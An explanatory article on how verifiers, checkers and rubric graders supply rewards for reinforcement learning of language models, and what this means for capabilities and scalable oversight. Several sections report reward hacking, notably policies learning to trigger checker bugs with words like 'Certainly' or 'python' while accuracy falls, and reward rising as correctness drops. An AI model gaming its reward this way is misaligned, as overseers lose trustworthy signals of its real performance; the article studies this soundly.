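# Do better verifiers speed up AI capabilities? Reinforcement learning, graders and safety strategy

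## What is a verifier, and how does reinforcement learning use one?

A verifier is any procedure that scores a piece of work. In artificial intelligence, the work is usually the output of a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The score is a number, such as 1 for a right answer to an arithmetic problem and 0 for a wrong one. Developers have long used verifiers to measure models. Since about 2024, they have also relied heavily on verifiers to train models through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score high more likely.

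AI safety researchers also want to use verifiers to help the people responsible for AI systems tell good work from bad. These systems produce more work than people can read, and some of it is too difficult for most people to judge. But a verifier that helps with this also produces scores that a developer can train on. Better verifiers might therefore make AI safer, bring more capable AI sooner, or do both. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how verifiers work and how training uses them.

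### Checkers, graders and environments

The simplest verifier is an answer key. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, comes with the correct number for each problem. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, uses a short program to extract the final number from each response and compare it with the key. A response scores 10 points if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. *Tülu 3* also uses small programs to test whether a response obeys an explicit instruction, such as a word limit.

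The usual verifier for code is a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Mathematical proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step, even in proofs that no person would read through. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

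Answer matches, test suites and proof checkers are programs that apply fixed rules, called *checkers* here. Checkers can still make mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug that let Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. A more common weakness is that ordinary test suites cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

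A *grader* is a verifier that is itself an AI model. For example, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a list of criteria for each medical question and had it score the responses. A grader can score work that has no answer key, such as an essay or medical advice, but it can also make any mistake a language model can make.

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model in training, and the *reward* is the number that the verifier gives to an attempt. An *environment* combines a task, the tools for attempting it and a verifier. For example, an environment might contain a folder of code with a known bug, a command line for editing and running the code, and a test suite that passes only once the bug is gone.

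### One training step

A language model picks each token partly at random, so giving it the same problem eight times will usually produce eight different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. In one step, the training software samples a group of attempts at a problem from the model and collects a reward for each from the verifier. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. A training run repeats this over thousands of problems.

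The most widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average of the group as the expectation. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

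advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that the policy makes 8 attempts at a problem, that 2 are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from one another, is √(2 × 6)/8, or 0.433. A right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong attempt has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two right attempts get a strong push up and the six wrong ones a weaker push down, and the pushes sum to zero. Other splits of the same eight attempts give other numbers:

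| Right attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt is encouraged or discouraged and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved more generally that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is greatest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

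Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about 66% of groups. Bay and Yearick calculated from measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups help but take more compute. Getting 95% of the signal that a very large group would give takes 11 attempts on a problem that the policy solves half the time, and 69 on one that it solves 5% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones, which reached the same performance faster. It also reports that the share of problems with every attempt right kept growing during training, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the policy improves.

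In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response reaches the right number through a mistaken argument, rewarding the response for its answer alone will reinforce the mistake along with the rest. GRPO's formula can use rewards from any verifier that returns a number. In its main experiment, *DeepSeekMath* scored attempts with a reward model, a neural network that had learned to predict quality, rather than with a checker.

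### Verifiable rewards and human feedback

Training against a checker is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term that Lambert and colleagues introduced in *Tülu 3*. An older method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), made chat assistants usable. In RLHF, people say which of two responses they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these judgments and train the policy against it. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a checking function.

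A reward model gives any response a graded score, but that score is a noisy guess at what people would prefer. A checker is less noisy, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, points out that successes may be rare and that the reward usually captures only a narrow part of quality. For example, code that passes its tests may still be unreadable. When Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdicts on GSM8K, the checker alone did better. But they also found that policies trained with a checker tended to score worse on average across all their evaluations when they moved far from the starting model. Developers use both methods. Lambert's textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that models trained with a great deal of RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF.

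### Why checking can be easier than doing

Training on a verifier's scores is most attractive where judging a solution takes much less effort than producing one. AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking can also be harder than proposing a solution. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

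Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. They use the phrase for a few distinct things, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts into three classes. Factual gaps resemble the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. Aesthetic gaps appear where someone can recognise great prose but not write it. Computational gaps, such as sudoku's, are rooted in the theory of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

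Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in language models in *Mind the Gap*, defining it as the improvement that comes from filtering. They sampled 128 responses to each problem, had a model score each one, kept the responses that scored well, and compared their accuracy with that of the whole set. If the kept responses are more accurate, the gap is positive and training can make use of the difference. On mathematics problems, the smallest models showed no positive gap with nearly any scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems. The size of the gap depends on the models as well as the task. When one model checked another's work, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered responses, the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds.

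A verifier can be poor even when the gap is positive. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models, which could usually recognise a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too. A grader with this flaw would reward out-of-date answers.

### Verifier's law

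Wei's essay goes on to a larger claim, which it calls *verifier's law*: how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees about which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
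- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

The GRPO example makes it fairly clear why these conditions would matter. A run needs a score for every attempt in every group, so a check that takes a day or needs an expert is impractical for most purposes. Noise also distorts what the policy learns. If the verifier wrongly passes one of the six bad attempts, the group appears to have three successes. The bad attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of the two good attempts falls from +1.73 to +1.29, so the policy learns the error as strongly as the right answer. Continuous rewards help when every attempt in a group fails, because eight failures that differ in quality still give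 the policy something to compare.

A task's place on this scale can change, which is probably the most practical part of Wei's argument. People can do work in advance that makes every later check easier. Checking an answer to a competition problem may mean solving the problem, but with an answer key it is trivial. Reading someone's code for errors is slow, but tests with good coverage can check each new solution in seconds. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but the list may omit a correct answer. On this view, being able to verify solutions is the same as being able to build an environment for reinforcement learning, so whoever writes the key or the tests has also done much of the work needed to train a model on the task.

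The "law" is a generalisation from experience, and Wei offers no proof. The main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has since solved most of them. Wei partly explains why this evidence is weaker than it looks. A benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison and cannot by itself show that verifiability caused AI's success.

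Some tasks meet most of the conditions and still provide no training signal. A lock with a random thirty-digit code checks any guess instantly and without error, but a policy that guesses will fail every time, so it will learn nothing from any group of attempts. The lock doesn't meet the fifth condition, a signal that one guess is closer than another. Wei suggests that averaging right-or-wrong rewards over many examples can supply a continuous reward, which works for a set of school problems of mixed difficulty but not for the lock. Easy checking helps most when the policy already succeeds now and then, or when the verifier can give partial credit.

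### Why overseers want verifiers

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, and counts labels, reward signals and critiques as forms of supervision. An earlier definition by Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasized making good use of limited human attention. Proposed methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and assistants that point out flaws in another model's work.

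Better verifiers are needed most for tasks that have no checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. People make systematic errors when they judge some fuzzy tasks. A policy trained on human approval of such work learns to produce what people approve of, and its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that good behaviour carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which they describe as improving the reward signal for the hard tasks, for example by breaking them into parts that people can check.

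By that description, overseers and developers have very similar aims. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of AI-assisted judges, argues that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could also improve the stronger one. A developer could feed into GRPO the same score that an overseer might use only to reject bad work or raise an alarm. It is harder to establish how far this has happened in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

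## How much of the progress in mathematics and code comes from having a checker?

Mathematics and programming have checkers that are easy to run and mostly reliable, and language models have improved at both very quickly. Wei's verifier's law attributes this improvement mainly to the checkers. But models are also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before reinforcement learning begins, so that earlier training may explain some of the improvement. Three well-documented training runs show what a model could do before and after training against a checker, and the gains differ greatly.

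### Before and after training

*Tülu 3*, the paper that gave RLVR its name, reported small gains from the method. Lambert and colleagues trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K and rose from 62.3% to 63.0% on MATH. RLVR was the last stage of training, after the models had learned from written examples and from preferences, so there may have been little left to gain from the checker.

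DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger jump. DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked examples. Half of the reward was for accuracy, which meant matching the known answer in mathematics or passing the tests in code. The other half was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

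DeepSeek chose fixed rules because it had found that policies learned to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. But the checker was only one reason for the result. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response, and accuracy jumped. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. It concludes that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlocked potential that the base model already had.

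The code results were more mixed. The final R1 model did better than 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but it improved little over DeepSeek's previous model on software engineering tasks. DeepSeek says it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to these tasks because they take so long to evaluate. This fits Wei's condition that a check should be fast.

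The clearest evidence for the checker's contribution comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its training. The team first trained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 human-written Lean proof steps. Relatively few problems exist in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements, and Lean checked each step. AlphaProof lost one point of reward for every step, which favoured short proofs.

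A bad translation could still be useful for training. Suppose a translation leaves out the condition that a number is positive, which makes the statement false. AlphaProof can search for a disproof, and Lean can check it. The original problem's answer key would be wrong for the altered problem, but AlphaProof doesn't need one.

The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. It started from a network already trained on human proofs, so the improvement during the run came from the system's own attempts and Lean's checks of them. Scores on three sets of unseen competition problems rose throughout. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a rate earlier versions could not match even with vastly more search. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three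 of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

Lean also helped after training had finished. Giving AlphaProof 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, up from 2 TPU-minutes, raised the share it solved by more than 10 percentage points on two of the test sets. The network didn't have to change, because a proof checker can pick out a valid proof from any number of failed attempts. Some of a checker's benefit to mathematics therefore comes from search, and would remain even if nobody trained on its results. Generating variants of each unsolved problem and training on those added another 15 points.

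### AI mathematics in late 2026

Systems that write Lean have since moved from competitions to research. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It worked from a plan prepared by people for the 8-dimensional proof, and directly from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

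On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof covers a generalized version and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Alpöge released the Lean code in place of a conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It was stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September.

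The Riemann proof could not have been accepted so quickly without a proof checker, since nobody could read its 17.4 million lines in a day. People have worked through some AI proofs themselves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes one such proof, of a weaker statement than the full hypothesis, and notes that this human checking sets it apart from other recent AI proofs.

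It is much harder to say how much the checker contributed to Claude's ability to find the proof. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues report the training data, the reward, the computing budget and the scores along the way. There appears to be no comparable public account for the models behind the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results. Training against Lean or answer keys very probably helped, but we can't tell from a finished proof how much came from that training and how much from a better base model, a longer search or Alpöge's guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That may be right, but it is a prediction about methods that outsiders know little about.

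### How an imperfect checker still teaches

Most training in mathematics and code uses answer matches and test suites, which make more mistakes than Lean does. Some simple algebra shows why training can work anyway. Suppose that a checker accepts right answers at rate T and wrong answers at rate F, and that the policy is right with probability p. Then:

expected reward = Tp + F(1 − p) = F + (T − F)p

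If T is 0.95 and F is 0.10, a rise in p from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the expected reward from 0.27 to 0.44. The reward overstates how good the policy is, but it still goes up when the policy improves, at 85% of the rate that a perfect checker would give. What matters for learning is the difference T − F:

| T | F | T − F | Reward at p = 0.2 | Reward at p = 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
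| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.44 | +0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.06 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one, on average, by T − F divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the second row of the table, at p = 0.2, this gap is 0.85/0.44, or about 1.9, compared with 1/0.4, or 2.5, for a perfect checker. In the paper's model, any positive T − F eventually leads the policy to right answers, so moderate noise changes only how long learning takes. A negative T − F leads the policy to wrong answers, and if T − F is zero, the policy drifts.

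The delay can still be considerable. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the policy's error rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the training time, rather than to the square of the training time as it would if the checker never did. Halving the remaining errors then requires training for twice as long in total, instead of about 1.4 times as long.

Experiments mostly agree with this. Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the rewards while training a small model to write Python, and learning reversed at about the point where T − F crossed zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but it learned nothing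 when the rewards were flipped on half of the questions.

However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, although T − F was still 0.4. Wrong acceptances also did more harm than wrong rejections when Rad and colleagues held T − F at 0.3. The model scored 14.6 if most of the errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 if most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

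The algebra also assumes that a checker's errors don't depend on how an answer is written, which isn't true of real checkers. It treats every wrong answer as having the same chance F of passing, and every right answer as having the same chance T.

### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers that match mathematical answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used ones on responses from several models. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on a harder set of problems. They might reject "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours". If half of a model's answers are right, these figures imply a T of 0.86 and an F of about 0.01, so T − F is about 0.85, much as in the worked example.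 The checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

*TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of these errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how its team inspected several checkers by hand before choosing one, but even that checker could make mistakes on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

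*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) measured the rejections more systematically. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection was therefore a mistake, and no person needed to judge it. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed about half of the time. Stray spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under that library's default setting, and these should be easy to fix.

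Xin also found a checker that accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, probably to allow for rounding, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was at least 10,000, and none when the correct number was smaller. Xin ran no training, and models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the acceptance rates are not estimates of T in a real training run.

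Wrong rejections may do less harm in GRPO than their frequency suggests. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem. A checker that cannot parse the form of a particular answer will tend to reject every correct attempt in the group. The group then gives no signal, which wastes computing power but doesn't teach the policy anything false. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of this correlation may only reflect how hard the problem is.

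Test suites for code more often err by accepting incorrect programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak and stronger test suites. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. In three families of models, wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training. Even so, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs.

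Lean can also reward the wrong thing, because it checks a proof against a formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement matches what somebody meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that found 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true or that nobody could prove.

Better checkers help, but in mathematics the improvement is small compared with the gain from having a checker at all. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose 14 points, from 41.0% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training with a small language model added to recheck the answers the rule-based checker had rejected. The average reached 57.3%, another 2.3 points, and training took about a quarter longer. Where a usable checker already exists, improving it further may not speed up capabilities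 very much.

### When the errors follow a pattern

Training suffers more when the policy can learn to trigger a checker's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers with specific errors built in. One checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to begin with that word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Another accepted any response that contained "python". The policy learned to write some code that was never run and then give an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

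The checker's error rate at the start showed almost none of the damage. F is very low at first because few responses contain "python" before training, and it rises as training makes such responses more common. A checker that accepted answers close to the right number had the same problem. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the policy then had little left to learn from. The tolerance that Xin found is a naturally occurring error of the same type, though much narrower.

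Wrong rejections were far less harmful, even when they followed a pattern. When a checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy switched to another format and eventually did about as well as it would have with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected answers in English, the policy answered in Chinese.

A developer may not notice that the checker's errors are growing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of attempts and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of attempts are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 10 points, while the share of correct attempts has fallen to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record is not enough to tell this situation from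 one in which every accepted answer is right. The record contains only the checker's verdicts, which would be the same in both cases. To find the errors, the developer needs independent information, such as an audit of a sample of the accepted answers.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a reward that ignores the answer sometimes appears to teach a model, although by the algebra above it should teach nothing, because T equals F. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the 500-problem version of MATH by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. For this model and this test, about three quarters of the gain did not require a working checker.

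Researchers disagree about the reason. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, a limit of 20% in either direction gives bounds of 0.72 and 1.08. Only the lower bound has any effect, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping cancels some of the downward pushes, so the policy drifts towards what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

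*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by tracing the gains to particular layers, which seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

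*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards with clipping mainly make the policy's choices less varied, and that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules.

These results should lower confidence in papers that report gains for Qwen models on older mathematics tests. They are weaker evidence against checkers in general, because random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. A random reward also could not have identified which of AlphaProof's proofs were valid.

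Starting scores may also be misleading. In the experiment with flipped rewards, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on the 500-problem test, but Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 64.6% on the same test before any training. The difference presumably comes from how each team prompted the model and extracted its answers. Part of a large rise from a very low starting score may therefore come from the model learning to give answers in a form the checker can read.

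### Does training only sharpen the base model?

A related argument is that RLVR makes a model more reliable without making it able to solve anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compares trained models with their base models over many attempts per problem, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but 256 attempts will include a success 99% of the time. Training might raise the 2% to 60%, which is a large gain at one attempt and almost none at 256.

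Yue and colleagues found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

The theory gives some support to this view. In the model of Rad and colleagues, if a policy never produces a right answer to a problem, its success rate on that problem stays at zero. They also show that where several correct approaches exist, the one most common at the start tends to crowd out the others, which would make the policy's solutions less varied.

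But a solution that is "already possible for the base model" can be so unlikely that it never appears in practice. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will produce a complete solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, about 36% of attempts will succeed. In a sense the training has only made existing abilities more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach for its users.

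Training could not start with that problem, because nearly every group of attempts would fail, but it could start with problems that need only a few of the same steps and move on to longer ones as the policy improved. In reply to Yue and colleagues, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model. AlphaProof's long training run is also evidence against a fixed ceiling. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, earlier versions should have been able to catch up by searching more, but they could not within the budgets that Hubert and colleagues tested.

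The evidence in this dispute comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. These results may be a poor guide to how much a checker adds to the largest models, whose developers publish much less about their training.

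## How is a rubric turned into a reward, and are the gains real?

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or whether a story is worth reading. To train models on such work, developers list what a good response should contain, and a grader marks each attempt against this list, called a *rubric*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several broad qualities such as clarity separately, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions are convenient for reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to add up.

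### From criteria to a number

Many later methods build on *Rubrics as Rewards*, the 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Their method starts from a question and a reference answer by an expert or a strong model. A language model reads both and writes 7 to 20 criteria, usually close to the lower limit. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and a response earns the credit by avoiding it. The policy then answers the question 16 times without seeing the rubric, and a grader decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

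reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Four of the seven criteria, slightly reworded, show how the weights work:

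| Criterion | Label | Weight | Reward if the answer misses only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Explains how severe the patient's condition is | Optional | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Does not omit the risk of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the important criterion keeps 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2, so it scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. The table also shows a weakness of adding up marks, which is that an answer with the wrong dose still scores 0.66 if everything else is right. Under the full seven-criterion rubric it would score 0.81, because the dose would make up a smaller share of the total weight.

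RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 1, is that the final answer matches the key. The formula then gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. More criteria allow partial credit, which gives GRPO something to learn from even when every answer in a group falls short.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries at Vanguard, an investment company. With an all-or-nothing reward, only 6.5% of groups contained any variation. They then asked experts to judge about 100 rewritten queries and turned their explanations into a four-part rubric. When they combined a grader's rubric score with a computed score for the search results, 44% of groups contained variation, and two measures of search quality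 improved by up to 6% and 6.7%.

A weighted sum is easy to inspect, but somebody has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This grader can treat a wrong dose as ruining an otherwise complete answer, which a fixed sum can't do. The single mark gave the best results overall, but it is harder to audit because nobody can see exactly which criterion lowered it.

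### What the first experiments found

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested it on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has hard multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than a model trained with GPT-4o-mini's plain scores out of 10 as the reward. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. Writing criteria for each prompt worked better than using the same general criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt.

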